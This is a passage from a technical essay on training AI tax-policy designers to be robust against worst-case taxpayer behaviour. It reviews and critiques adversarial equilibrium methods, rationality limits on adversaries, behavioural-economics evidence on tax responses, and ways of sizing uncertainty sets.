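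Recent work pays more attention to what the players can observe. *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (2026) trains a trading agent against an adversary that alters macroeconomic conditions. The trader cannot see these changes directly, so it has to form beliefs about them from what it observes. Agrawal separately studied an adversary that tampers with what an agent sees, and proved that a robust defence can require memory even when the environment depends only on its current state. A tax designer that relies on people to report their own income could face the same problem, and a schedule based only on this year's reports might not be enough.

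Robust Markov games also assume that every player plans for the worst case. Each worker would prepare for the model that is worst for that worker, and two workers might prepare for models that cannot both be true. A government that wants a robust tax has no reason to think that its taxpayers plan this way. The usual equilibrium also does not let the designer move first, as a Stackelberg leader does.

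## Worst-case responses of taxpayers in a simulated economy

A tax designer can move first and still prepare for the worst case if an adversary chooses how taxpayers respond to each tax. In *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023) built such an adversary and used it to train a designer in the AI Economist's four-worker economy. The first version of the paper appeared in 2021, a year after the AI Economist, and few researchers have followed it up.

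The method starts from the nominal model and covers every response that would be roughly sensible for people with that model's preferences, so it does not need a list of behavioural models.

### One tax can have several equilibria

A worker's best response to a tax may depend on what other workers do. Suppose two workers can each either specialize and trade or make everything themselves. Tax Q takes a little more from trade than tax P does, and compensates anyone who cannot find a trading partner. The table gives the workers' incomes.

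| Workers' choices | Tax P | Tax Q |
|---|---|---|
| Both trade | 10 each | 9 each |
| Only one trades | 2 for the trader, 6 for the other | 7 for the trader, 6 for the other |
| Neither trades | 6 each | 6 each |

Tax P has one equilibrium in which both workers trade and another in which neither does, because a worker who tries to trade alone earns only 2. Total income is 20 in the first and 12 in the second. Under tax Q, a worker earns more by trading whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is the one in which both trade, with a total income of 18. If the simulated workers happen to learn to trade under P, the designer records 20 and prefers P to Q, but real workers might settle on self-sufficiency instead.

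Ordinary training gives the designer one sampled response to each tax, so the result can flatter the tax. Repeating the training with other random seeds may not help, since the same learning algorithm can favour the same equilibrium every time. Zhao and colleagues therefore train the designer on

max_π min_{x ∈ X(π)} W(π, x)

Here x is a pattern of behaviour for all the workers, and X(π) is the set of patterns they might adopt under policy π. This is maxmin over responses, which picks the policy with the highest worst-case score. If X contains all the equilibria, P's worst-case score is 12 and Q's is 18, so the designer picks Q.

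Earlier research on Stackelberg games helped security services plan airport patrols and protect wildlife from poachers. Some of it assumed the worst about the follower's aims, and some assigned probabilities to them. But it usually assumed a single follower, or followers who do not affect one another, and that assumption does not fit taxpayers who trade with each other.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

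X could include only behaviour that is best for each worker whatever the others do, but that set is often empty, as it is under tax P. A Nash equilibrium requires only that each worker's choice is a best reply to the others' choices, but it assumes that workers choose independently.

Zhao and colleagues use a broader concept, the coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). It is a probability distribution over everyone's actions together, such that no worker expects to gain by ignoring it and committing in advance to one fixed action. In symbols, x is a CCE if, for every worker i and every alternative action a_i′,

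E_{a∼x}[ u_i(a) ] ≥ E_{a∼x}[ u_i(a_i′, a_{−i}) ]

where a lists all the workers' actions and a_{−i} lists everyone's except worker i's.

A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) allows workers to coordinate on shared information. Suppose both workers under tax P trade when the economic news is good and stay self-sufficient when it is bad, and each kind of news is equally likely. Each earns 8 on average. A worker who switched to always trading or never trading would earn 6, so neither gains by switching. This pattern is a CCE but not a Nash equilibrium, because both workers' choices depend on the same news. Every Nash equilibrium is also a CCE, so a tax that does well under every CCE also does well under every Nash equilibrium.

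An ε-CCE allows each worker to forgo a gain of up to ε_i:

E_{a∼x}[ u_i(a) ] + ε_i ≥ E_{a∼x}[ u_i(a_i′, a_{−i}) ]

Under tax Q, both workers could stay self-sufficient even though each would gain 1 by trading. This behavior is an ε-CCE if ε is at least 1, and it lowers tax Q's worst case from 18 to 12.

### What epsilon covers

A small mistake by a taxpayer can greatly reduce the welfare a tax produces. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a game they call Samuelson's game, restated here in terms of taxes. An ambitious tax yields welfare of 100 if a worker responds as expected and 50 if not, while a cautious tax yields 99 either way. Under both taxes, the worker gets 100 from the expected response and 99 from the other. An ordinary designer assumes the worker will choose the 100, so it picks the ambitious tax. A designer that allows for any response within ε of the worker's best also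 considers a worker who settles for 99 if ε is 1 or more. It therefore picks the cautious tax, giving up 1 to avoid a possible loss of 50.

In their Proposition 1, Zhao and colleagues argue that a large enough ε covers three departures from the nominal model:

- **Misjudged utilities:** the worker's real utility differs from the simulated one by up to γ_s.
- **Imperfect optimization:** the worker could gain up to γ_p by changing its behaviour.
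- **Far-sightedness:** the worker accepts a loss now to influence later policy, and discounts the future by a factor γ_m. The workers in the earlier example who refused to build for a year to get a lower tax were doing this.

They set

ε_i = max{ ‖u_i‖ / (1 − γ_m), γ_s, 2γ_p }

where ‖u_i‖ is the largest utility, positive or negative, that the worker can get.

The idea is sound, but the formula for ε needs correcting. Imperfect optimization requires only ε = γ_p, by the definition of an ε-CCE, but the error in simulated utilities, γ_s, must be doubled. Suppose that under tax Q the simulated utility of trading is 0.5 too high and that of self-sufficiency is 0.5 too low. If a real self-sufficient worker would gain nothing by unilaterally switching to trading, the simulator still shows a forgone gain of 1, twice the largest error. When both problems are present, ε must be 2γ_s + γ_p because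 the two errors can add up.

If utilities run from 0 to 1, the term for far-sighted workers is so large that every possible behaviour counts as an ε-CCE. No change of action can gain a worker more than 1, but the formula gives an ε above 1 for any positive γ_m.

These corrections do not affect the training algorithm, because researchers choose ε by trial. But they mean that nobody should use the formula to convert measurements of people's mistakes into a value of ε. A larger ε also does not add actions that the simulation lacks, such as hiding income.

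### Why the worst equilibrium is hard to find

If ten workers each choose among five actions, there are 5^10, or about 9.8 million, possible combinations, and a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) assigns a probability to each one. Each additional worker multiplies the number of combinations by five. Finding the CCE that is worst for the designer is NP-hard in general, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that no one knows how to solve quickly.

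Siddharth Barman and Katrina Ligett showed in 2015 that even a much easier task can be intractable. For some objectives, it is NP-hard to find any coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) that scores higher than the lowest-scoring one. If the objective is harm to the designer, the lowest-scoring equilibrium is the least harmful one. A simulation could therefore keep returning the least harmful responses, with no efficient way to check for worse ones.

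Zhao and colleagues get around this in smooth games, where a limit applies to how much other people's behaviour can spoil one person's attempt to do better. Let c_i be player i's cost and C the total cost. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for any two patterns of behaviour x and x*,

Σ_i E[ c_i(x_i*, x_{−i}) ] ≤ λ E[C(x*)] + μ E[C(x)]

The left side takes each player's cost if that player alone switched from x to x*, and adds these up. If x is an equilibrium, no player can lower its cost by switching alone, so C(x) is no larger than the left side. When μ is below 1, rearranging gives

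C(x) ≤ ρ C(x*), where ρ = λ / (1 − μ)

The ratio ρ is called the robust price of anarchy. It limits how much worse an equilibrium can be than the best coordinated behaviour.

Theorem 1 applies this to an adversary. Writing D(x) for the harm that x does to the designer, it gives an algorithm that finds an ε-CCE with

D(x) ≥ (1/ρ) max_{x* ∈ CCE} D(x*) − ε

The running time grows only polynomially with the number of workers, the number of actions, ρ and 1/ε. The theorem requires smoothness both in the workers' real game and in one where every worker cares only about harming the designer. Its ρ combines the constants from both games.

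The algorithm starts with a guess about how much harm an equilibrium could do. The workers then play repeatedly, each adjusting its behaviour until no single fixed action would have done better on average. After each round, the algorithm checks which workers could still gain by deviating and whether the harm falls short of the guess. It gives the largest of these gaps more weight in the next round. Its answer is the workers' average behaviour over all rounds. If that answer fails the checks, the algorithm tries a lower guess.

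In linear congestion games, such as drivers choosing among roads where delay rises in a straight line with traffic, 1/ρ is 0.4. The algorithm is certain to find an equilibrium at least 40% as harmful as the worst one, apart from the small error ε. Suppose the same factor applied to a tax, with harm measured as the shortfall from a maximum welfare of 100. If the worst equilibrium yields welfare of 40, its harm is 60, and the algorithm might find only an equilibrium with a harm of 24. The designer would then believe that welfare could never fall below 76.

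That error is in the dangerous direction for a maxmin designer, but a guarantee with this error is still much better than none. Zhao and colleagues do not prove that the AI Economist's economy is smooth, so the theorem motivates using the method for taxes but does not guarantee the result.

### How the adversary trains the taxpayers

For the tax experiments, Zhao and colleagues replaced the theorem's learning procedure with ordinary reinforcement learning, which copes with larger problems. For each policy the designer tries, the simplified algorithm works like this:

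1. Estimate each worker's regret, meaning how much utility it could gain by changing only its own behaviour. (This is a different quantity from the designer's regret in minimax regret.)
2. Adjust a multiplier λ_i for each worker. If the worker's regret is above ε, raise the multiplier; if it is below ε, lower it.
3. Train the workers for several rounds with the reward (λ_i u_i − W) / (1 + λ_i), where u_i is the worker's own utility and W is the designer's welfare.
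4. Repeat these steps, then give the designer the average welfare as its reward.

The multiplier λ_i sets how much weight a worker gives its own utility relative to harming the designer by lowering welfare. At λ_i = 20, the starting value in the tax experiment, its own utility has 20 times the weight. At λ_i = 0, its only objective is to lower welfare. A worker that sacrifices too much of its own utility to do harm has high regret, which raises its multiplier and makes it give its own utility more weight again.

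Zhao and colleagues tested the adversary on its own in a game where one player controls the row and another the column of a position on a 4×4 grid. In the game's only equilibrium, both players pursue their own interest and end up worse off than if they had cooperated, while a passive observer, standing in for the designer, does well. Ordinary training led the players to this equilibrium. With a larger ε, they moved away from it, the observer's reward fell and the players' regret rose, as intended. When the researchers fixed the multipliers instead of adjusting them, the players never reached the same harmful patterns.

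### Results in a matrix game

The next experiment gave the designer an active role in a four-player game with a random 7×7×7×7 table of payoffs. Zhao and colleagues trained designers against several kinds of players, then tested them on all kinds (higher scores are better). Hostile players received their usual reward minus Q times the designer's reward, and risk-averse players had a curved utility with parameter η.

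| Designer trained against | Original players | Hostile, Q = 0.25 | Hostile, Q = 1 | Risk-averse, η = 0.05 | Risk-averse, η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original players | 104 | −6 | −232 | 383 | 352 |
| Hostile, Q = 0.25 | 143 | 65 | −191 | 236 | 292 |
| Hostile, Q = 1 | 131 | −23 | −47 | 286 | 290 |
| Risk-averse, η = 0.05 | −20 | −112 | −222 | 404 | 464 |
| Risk-averse, η = 0.2 | −53 | −150 | −283 | 465 | 358 |
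| Worst-case responses, ε = −10 | 227 | 49 | −137 | 265 | 292 |
| Worst-case responses, ε = 50 | 221 | 48 | −53 | 460 | 481 |

With ε = 50, the designer was the best or within the margin of error of the best against every kind of player. Training against one kind of hostile or risk-averse player protected the designer against a much narrower range of players. This is good evidence for the method, but it comes from one game, and Zhao and colleagues kept only the better half of the 20 designers they trained with each method.

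In the first column, the designer trained on the original players scored 104, while the one with ε = −10 scored 227. This is puzzling, because the designer trained on the original players should have done best against them. Zhao and colleagues say that a small ε leaves the players no room to act as adversaries, so the adversary is unlikely to explain all of the gain. The new procedure may have helped the designer learn the game better. The standard error of each score is about 50, so chance may also have contributed.

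### Results for taxes

In the tax experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained designers on workers with an η of 0.23 and an entropy bonus α of 0.025. They then tested the tax policies on workers with other values of η, and on workers with a larger α, which makes their choices noisier. They compared the robust policy with ordinary AI Economist policies, Saez's formula, the 2018 US federal rates and no taxes. They scored each policy by multiplying equality by productivity.

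| Policy | Training population | η of 0.11 | η of 0.19 | η of 0.27 | α of 0.25 | α of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 326 | 527 | 427 | 162 | 248 | 112 |
| US federal rates | 335 | 637 | 497 | 150 | 270 | 121 |
| Saez's formula | 381 | 597 | 487 | 189 | 265 | 127 |
| Robust (ε = −30) | 375 | 646 | 514 | 164 | 266 | 131 |
| Ordinary | 386 | 628 | 515 | 123 | 267 | 129 |
| Ordinary, trained at η = 0.11 | 253 | 683 | 506 | 140 | 255 | 129 |
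| Ordinary, trained at η = 0.19 | 308 | 665 | 543 | 82 | 256 | 131 |
| Ordinary, trained at η = 0.27 | 339 | 603 | 477 | 137 | 266 | 129 |
| Ordinary, trained at α = 0.25 | 324 | 625 | 501 | 121 | 263 | 128 |
| Ordinary, trained at α = 2.5 | 104 | 636 | 246 | 49 | 251 | 135 |

The ordinary policy is fragile. It scores highest on its own training population, but when η rises from 0.23 to 0.27 it does worse than having no taxes. The robust policy scores slightly lower than the ordinary policy on the training population (375 against 386) but higher at η = 0.27 (164 against 123). It also beats the ordinary policy by 3% at η = 0.11. On the other three populations, the two policies score within 2 points of each other.

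In the tax simulation, the robust policy does not always score within standard error of the best policy, although Zhao and colleagues summarize the table by saying that it does so on all agent types. Their summary does hold for the matrix game with ε = 50. On the training population of taxpayers, the robust policy's 375 ± 9 is just about within standard error of the best score, 386 ± 2. It scores 646 ± 6 against a best of 683 ± 7 at η = 0.11, 514 ± 12 against 543 ± 6 at η = 0.19, and 164 ± 9 against 189 ± 1 at η = 0.27. On the two noisy populations it falls 4 points below the best score, with standard errors of 1 or 2.

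Some of these comparisons are demanding because the best policies at η = 0.11 and 0.19 came from designers trained on exactly those populations. At η = 0.27, though, Saez's formula, which needs no reinforcement learning, performs best, and the robust policy does about as well as no taxes.

The designer trained at η = 0.27 makes the result harder to interpret. It was tested on the same population it was trained on and still scored only 137, less than the 162 it could have scored by not taxing anyone. Because the populations matched, its low score came from poor optimization. The ordinary policy's 123 may therefore reflect poor optimization as well as fragility, and some of the robust policy's advantage may come from better training. The robust method also used more computing power, 95 processors against 15.

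The selection of designers also favoured the robust method at η = 0.27. The researchers trained 15 robust designers and kept the nine that did best on a validation population with η = 0.27. They chose ε = −30 from five candidates in a similar way. The other methods had nine designers each and no such selection. The robust method's largest gain is therefore on the one population that the researchers used to select its designers, so that population was not really unseen.

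They then discarded the six worst evaluation runs for each method because some runs had failed to stabilize. This seems to leave three of nine runs. Discarding the same number for each method may be fair when comparing methods, but it hides how often a method fails, which matters a great deal to a government that wants protection from the worst case.

### The 15% gain and the negative epsilon

In their abstract, Zhao and colleagues report that their tax policy improves welfare by 15%, "even when facing previously unseen boundedly rational RL taxpayers", but they do not state the baseline. The figure matches the robust policy's gain over no taxes on the training population (375 against 326). On the unseen populations, that gain ranges from 1% to 23%.

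On the same population, the ordinary AI Economist policy beats no taxes by 18% and Saez's formula beats no taxes by 17%, so the 15% is not a gain over ordinary training.

The value ε = −30 is harder to explain, and Zhao and colleagues do not discuss it. Regret can be negative in a CCE. In the earlier example, where workers trade when the news is good, each earns 8 but could earn only 6 from any fixed action, so each has a regret of −2. Taken literally, a limit of −30 requires every worker to do at least 30 better than it could with any fixed action. This is stricter than an ordinary equilibrium and does not allow for workers' mistakes.

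The published formulas add to the confusion. The algorithm as printed changes each multiplier by

λ_i ← λ_i − α_λ (r_i − ε)

where r_i is the worker's estimated regret and α_λ is a learning rate. With this sign, a worker that sacrifices too much of its own utility becomes more hostile, and at ε = −30 nearly every worker would keep becoming more hostile. The formula for the overall objective has the same problem. But in the two-player test, regret rose with ε, which makes sense only if the program raised the multiplier when regret was too high.

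If the tax experiment used that rule too, the multipliers would have kept rising from 20, so the workers would have been only mildly hostile at first and even less so later. The robust tax policy would then have had little training against worst-case responses. Another possibility is that the regret estimates were too low, because they came from a limited search for improvements, and that a negative ε compensated for this. Under either explanation, ε = −30 does not mean that the policy can withstand workers who forgo 30 units of utility.

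### Later work

The closest successor is the adversarial training that Agrawal and colleagues carried out in their larger, macroeconomic simulator.

Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, deal with multiple equilibria in another way, by replacing Nash equilibrium with one in which agents are risk-averse and choose noisily, as in the quantal response formula. This equilibrium is unique and changes smoothly as payoffs change. In their experiments, agents trained this way did about as well as others when paired with familiar partners, and much better than Nash-based agents when paired with unfamiliar ones. A tax designer could use the same idea to avoid being misled by a lucky choice of equilibrium. But it would then rely on a single prediction for each tax, which could be wrong if real people choose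 less noisily or are more willing to take risks than the simulated ones.

In *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Gai and colleagues (2025) study robust Markov games with many agents, where the data needed for training can grow exponentially with the number of agents. They call formulating the uncertainty set a notorious open challenge.

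## Keeping adversarial agents believable

If simulated taxpayers learn only to harm the designer, they will do things that almost no real person would do. In the earlier two-worker example, a worker under tax P earns 10 by trading if the other also trades, 2 by trading if the other does not, and 6 by being self-sufficient. Under tax Q, trading is always the better choice. Suppose each worker can also sit idle and earn nothing. Workers who care only about lowering total income will both sit idle under either tax, so the designer records 0 for both taxes and cannot tell which is better. If the workers were slightly less hostile, the designer might cut taxes to prevent a strike that no real person would join.

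In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), Niklas Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage, meaning that an agent's training objective leads it to act against its own interests in the underlying game. Zhao and colleagues' limit on workers' regret is one of several ways to prevent it.

### Rational Policy Gradient

Lauffer and colleagues require an adversarial agent's behaviour to be the best reply to at least one way its partners could behave:

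max_{π_i} O_i(π_1, …, π_m), subject to π_i ∈ BR(π′_{−i}) for some π′_{−i}

O_i is the adversarial objective, such as damage to a victim, and BR is the set of best replies. The partners' behaviour π′_{−i} can be anything they are able to do, whether or not they do it.

Requiring each worker's action to be a best reply to some belief about the other worker rules out sitting idle, because self-sufficiency always earns more. Under tax P, trading and self-sufficiency can each be a best reply, so the adversary can use both. It does the most harm by having only one worker trade, which gives a total income of 8. This is worse than either equilibrium because the trader wrongly expects the other worker to trade too. Under tax Q, the adversary has to let both workers trade, for a total income of 18, so the designer can now learn that Q is safer.

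This test still allows real threats. In the game of chicken, for example, driving straight is the best reply to someone who will swerve, so the adversary drives straight and the victim learns to swerve.

It is hard to check directly whether a suitable partner exists, so the training method creates one. It gives each adversarial agent a partner called a manipulator and uses two copies of the game:

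1. In the first copy, the adversarial agent plays with its manipulator and learns only to increase its own reward.
2. In the second copy, the adversarial agent plays with the victim, and the simulator measures the damage.
3. The manipulator adjusts its behaviour in the first copy so that the habits the agent learns there do more damage in the second.
4. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator.

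The third step uses opponent shaping, in which one agent takes into account how its behaviour affects what another agent learns. If θ_i and θ_M are the network parameters of the adversarial agent and its manipulator, the updates are

θ_i′ = θ_i + α ∇_{θ_i} U_i(θ_i, θ_M)

θ_M ← θ_M + β ∇_{θ_M} O_i(θ_i′, θ_victim)

where α and β are learning rates and U_i is the agent's own reward. The manipulator can influence the damage because θ_i′ depends on θ_M. The adversarial agent also does a little of its training with the victim. Otherwise the manipulator could cause damage simply by leaving the agent unprepared for the victim.

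Lauffer and colleagues tested the method in matrix games, the cooking game Overcooked, a simplified version of the card game Hanabi, and STORM. In STORM, two agents collect red and green coins and score when they meet with matching colours.

One Overcooked experiment shows how self-sabotage can look like a real weakness. A standard method for finding different strategies trains agents to do well with their own partners and badly with others. In a small kitchen, its agents scored 240 with their own partners and about 1 with others. The second score was low because the agents stood in front of the plates to block unfamiliar partners, rather than because their strategies were incompatible. With the rationality requirement, agents scored 240 both with their own partners and with others.

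The method also found a real weakness in a cook trained with copies of itself. The cook relied on partners walking around it clockwise, and a rational adversary that walked the other way reduced the score from 240 to 4.6.

The table shows rewards in a version of STORM where the agents cannot see each other. The columns are attacks on finished agents.

| How the agent was trained | Ordinary attack | Rational attack on reward | Rational attack on regret |
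|---|---|---|---|
| With copies of itself | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against an ordinary adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Against a rational adversary | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a rational, regret-seeking adversary | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The ordinary attacker collects no coins, so every agent scores zero and the test is uninformative. Agents trained against such an adversary never learn the game. In the first row, the attack on reward missed a weakness that the attack on regret exposed, which is a reason for caution about using rational attacks as a safety test.

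Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that training converges to rational behaviour. The version of their method for finding different strategies also takes roughly six times as long as training agents with copies of themselves.

### From game partners to taxpayers

The method would need changes before it could train a tax designer. Its tests used two players with equal standing, whereas a taxpayer responds to a tax schedule already in force. If the method treated the designer as one of the worker's possible partners, it would allow the worker to quit at any tax rate, because quitting is the best response to a rate of 100%. Researchers would have to make workers respond to the actual schedule and let them be wrong only about one another, and perhaps about future taxes.

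Manipulators would then play the other workers in a copy of the economy with the same taxes. Giving each of 100 workers a manipulator would double the number of networks, although similar workers could share one. The designer would not need a manipulator, because it already pursues its own aim.

### A cap on sacrifice

The worker with 100 coins and the materials for a 10-coin house is a convenient case for comparing limits. At a 30% tax, building the house raises the worker's utility by about 0.31 and yields 3 coins in tax. An adversary would try to make the worker refuse to build it.

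If the limit is a cap on how much utility a worker may sacrifice, the adversary can make the worker refuse only when the cap is at least 0.31. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define a suitable measure of what an action a gives up in situation s:

L(a, s) = Q\*(s, a°) − Q\*(s, a)

Q\* is the total future reward from taking an action and acting optimally afterwards, and a° is the best action. Researchers would need to decide whether the cap applies to each decision or to the whole episode. A cap of 0.31 per decision lets the worker refuse every such house, while the same cap over the whole episode allows only one refusal.

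Some people do stop working to reduce tax revenue. Lévy-Garboua, Masclet and Montmarquette (2008), in *A Behavioral Laffer Curve*, paired 208 participants in Montreal. One member of each pair decoded numbers for pay, and the other received the tax, at a rate of 12%, 28%, 50% or 79%. When a computer picked the rate at random, revenue kept rising with the rate. When the partner receiving the tax chose it, revenue peaked at 50% and fell at 79%. *A Micro-foundation for the Laffer Curve In a Real Effort Experiment*, an earlier version of the study, describes workers who wanted to hurt the person setting the tax and even refused to work.

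A cap on sacrifice can allow some of this, because spite costs a worker less as taxes rise. At a 79% tax, a worker gave up 21 units of pay to deprive the partner of 79, whereas at 12% the worker would have had to give up 88 to deprive the partner of 12. However, the pairs stayed together for 18 rounds, so some workers may have been bargaining for a lower rate. A single taxpayer among millions also has much less power to punish a government than these workers had to punish their partners.

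The cap wrongly excludes costly protests and large mistakes, such as misreading the tax schedule and turning down well-paid work. It also allows small errors that are implausibly well coordinated. With a cap of 0.2, every worker could refuse to build at a 34% tax, although nothing would lead them all to make the same mistake at once.

### Rational under some belief

Lauffer and colleagues' requirement, adapted to a fixed tax, leads to a different result. If the house sells for 10 coins whatever other workers do, no belief about them makes refusing to build worthwhile, so the adversary has to let the worker build. If the requirement also allows beliefs about future taxes, the worker can refuse in the hope of a lower rate next year.

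This limit excludes any mistake that no belief could justify, however small. It also excludes spite and protest unless researchers include them in the utility function, which requires deciding how spiteful people are. It can allow collective refusal to pay if the simulation includes that option. A person might reasonably refuse if they expect so many others to refuse that the government cannot prosecute them all.

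But the limit also allows beliefs that no sensible person would keep. Under tax P, a worker could trade alone for ten years, earning 2 a year instead of 6, because trading would be best if the other worker joined in. Researchers could require beliefs to fit what a worker has already seen, but they would then have to model how quickly people learn.

### Closeness to human data

Researchers can instead train a model on records of real behaviour and penalize the adversary for departing from that model. If few people in the records turn down work at a 30% tax, the adversary is penalized for making the worker refuse the house. Lauffer and colleagues mention a related method by Paresh Chaudhary and colleagues, who let an adversary search only among behaviours that a generative model can produce.

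If the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the adversary can never use an action that the model gives zero probability, because the penalty would be infinite. Records of past taxes might contain no examples of how people would avoid a new one.

The British poll tax shows how misleading records can be. In *Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion*, Besley, Jensen and Persson (2019) measured unpaid local taxes in 346 councils in England and Wales from 1980 to 2009. Before 1990, people left just under 3% of the tax unpaid on average, with little variation between councils. In 1990 the government replaced the property tax with an equal charge on nearly every adult, which many people considered unfair. Average evasion rose to between 10% and 15%.

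A model fitted to the 1980s would have given this almost no chance of happening. If 1,000 people each had an independent 3% chance of not paying, the chance that 150 or more would not pay would be less than one in 10^50. But people influence one another. Besley and colleagues suggest that evasion carries less stigma when more people evade, which would also explain why evasion fell only gradually after the government abolished the tax in 1993. Some of the initial rise may simply have occurred because the poll tax also charged many people who had not owed the old tax.

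Keeping agents close to the data can also preserve habits that no longer make sense. A model trained only on tax rates of 20% to 40% might predict that people would keep building at 90%, and the penalty would then discourage the adversary from making them stop.

### Risk-averse quantal response equilibrium

The equilibrium that Gonzales and colleagues used, with risk-averse agents who choose noisily, draws on behavioural economics and can also limit an adversary. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, call it the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE). The risk its players dislike is uncertainty about what others will do. Each player i judges a strategy x_i by

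min_p [ U_i(x_i, p) + (1/τ) D_KL(p‖x_{−i}) ]

where an imaginary adversary distorts the other players' actual behaviour x_{−i} into p. The penalty is Hansen and Sargent's, with 1/τ in place of θ, so a higher τ makes it smaller. As before, λ sets the amount of noise in players' choices. In an RQE, no player can do better by these standards by changing strategy alone. As τ approaches zero, this becomes an ordinary quantal response equilibrium. If λ approaches zero while τ grows without limit, each player follows maxmin.

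Researchers could model the taxpayers this way, or they could make the designer the risk-averse player and let its adversary distort the taxpayers' behaviour. Suppose a risk-averse designer wants revenue and λ is 0.1, so the worker refuses the house 4% of the time at a 30% tax. The designer's adversary raises this to 48% if τ is 1 and to 95% if τ is 2. Choosing between taxes of 20% and 30%, the designer picks 30% if τ is 1 and 20% if τ is 2.

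In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) trained agents with adversaries that stay close to their partners' current behaviour. In one test, pairs of language models debated school mathematics problems. The share of problems that both models got right rose from 71% to 85% for a small model paired with a larger one it had not trained with, and by 2 to 4 percentage points for the other five pairs. All the partners were AI models, so the results do not show that the adversaries behaved like people.

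Mazumdar and colleagues matched average human play in 13 laboratory games to within 1%, but this is weaker evidence about people than it appears, because they chose the parameters to fit the play they were explaining. A two-player RQE has four parameters and average play in one of these games is only two numbers, so it is easy to fit any single game closely. Such a fit does not show that the same parameters would predict behaviour under a new tax.

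The conditions for the mathematical guarantees are also harder to meet in a large population. With the penalties used for those 13 games, Mazumdar and colleagues can guarantee efficient computation for two similar players if λ × τ is at least 1. For 100 similar workers, the product has to be at least 99, so the workers would have to be extremely noisy or extremely cautious. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025) extends the guarantees to games without a fixed end, but only for two players who are not too patient.

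RQE accounts for error but not for protest against an unfair tax. In the Montreal experiment, a worker earned the same from each task whether a computer or a partner had set the tax rate. RQE predicts the same response in both cases if τ and λ stay fixed and the utility function counts only the worker's own pay and effort.

It can also allow absurd responses if they do enough damage. Quantal response gives every available action some probability, and the adversary multiplies the odds of a harmful action by e^(τ × harm). If τ times the harm is 20, a one-in-a-million response becomes almost certain. Shi and colleagues propose a related limit that uses a ball of fixed radius around the average outcome of other people's behaviour instead of a penalty. The adversary has to stay inside the ball, however much damage it could do outside.

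### Testing plausibility for an untried tax

Nobody can observe how people respond to a tax that no government has tried, but researchers can use past reforms to test a limit on how simulated people behave. They could fit the limit to data from before a reform and check whether it permits what people did afterwards. A limit fitted to data from British councils in the 1980s and tested on data from 1990 would probably fail if it assumed that taxpayers act independently of one another. A very loose limit would pass every such test, so researchers should also report how much other behaviour it permits.

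Even when a limit is tight, passing the test is weak evidence that the limit is realistic. Most records describe ordinary behaviour, while an adversary searches for the most harmful behaviour the limit allows, where data are scarcest. People may also respond to the next reform in a way they never responded to earlier ones. The cause of a response can be hard to measure even in hindsight. Besley and colleagues, for example, infer that people had become less willing to pay from the rise in evasion itself.

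Laboratory experiments can test taxes that no government has tried, but the Montreal results suggest that people also care who chose the tax and why. They might treat an AI designer's tax like one drawn at random or like one a partner chose out of greed, and an experiment that varied only the tax rate would not show which.

When researchers doubt that people would respond to a tax in a particular way, they can train the AI policy designer once with that response allowed and once with it forbidden. If the recommended tax barely changes, they do not need to settle whether the response is plausible. If the tax changes a lot, that response is worth studying first, perhaps in a small trial.

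## Choosing the size of the uncertainty set

A maxmin designer can take too much risk or be too cautious to act, depending on which behavioural models the researchers put in its uncertainty set. Consider the earlier worker, who has 100 coins and can build a 10-coin house. Suppose the designer maximises guaranteed revenue, and the researchers' best guess for η is 0.23.

| Values of η in the set | Best tax rate | Guaranteed revenue (coins) |
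|---|---|---|
| 0.23 only | 39% | 3.9 |
| 0.21 to 0.25 | 33% | 3.3 |
| 0.16 to 0.30 | 15% | 1.5 |
| 0.12 to 0.34 | any | 0 |

If the set contains only an η of 0.23 and the real value is 0.24, the worker refuses to build at a 39% tax and the revenue is zero. The widest set includes a worker with an η of 0.34, who would not build even without a tax. The guaranteed revenue is then zero at every rate, so maxmin ranks a 5% tax and a 100% tax equally. Under minimax regret, that worker does not affect the choice, and the designer chooses about 32%.

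### Models that the data cannot rule out

Researchers usually start from a nominal model and then decide how far from it the uncertainty set should extend. Barlevy notes that they can make this choice less arbitrary by leaving out models that they could easily reject in favour of the nominal one using past data.

This requires a measure of distance between models. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which economists call relative entropy. If the nominal model gives outcome x the probability p(x) and an alternative gives it q(x), the relative entropy of the alternative is

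D(q‖p) = Σ_x q(x) log( q(x)/p(x) )

An entropy ball of radius r contains every distribution q for which D(q‖p) is at most r. For example, if the nominal model predicts that 4% of workers will refuse to build at some tax rate, a ball of radius 0.05 contains every refusal rate from zero to about 11.5%.

A radius of 0.05 means little to most people. Lars Hansen, Thomas Sargent and their co-authors therefore translate it into a detection error probability. Imagine a statistician who has T observations and must decide whether p or q produced them, choosing whichever model makes the data more likely. The detection error probability is the average of two error rates:

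½ [ Pr(choose q when p is true) + Pr(choose p when q is true) ]

A detection error probability of 0.5 means that the data are no better than a coin toss for telling the two models apart, and a value near zero means that a statistician would almost never choose the wrong one. *Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia* (2015), which uses 74 observations, follows a common convention of accepting values of 0.2 or more.

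Suppose the nominal model predicts that a tax rise will reduce hours worked by 3% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between regions, and that researchers have independent data from 100 regions. A rival model predicts a 4% fall with the same spread. The statistician picks the model whose prediction is closer to the sample average, so the dividing line is 3.5%. With 100 regions, the sample average has a standard error of 0.5 points. The dividing line is therefore one standard error from either prediction, which gives a detection error probability of 16%. The rival is excluded from the set because this is below 20%. A model that predicts a 3.8% fall has a detection error probability of 21% and is included.

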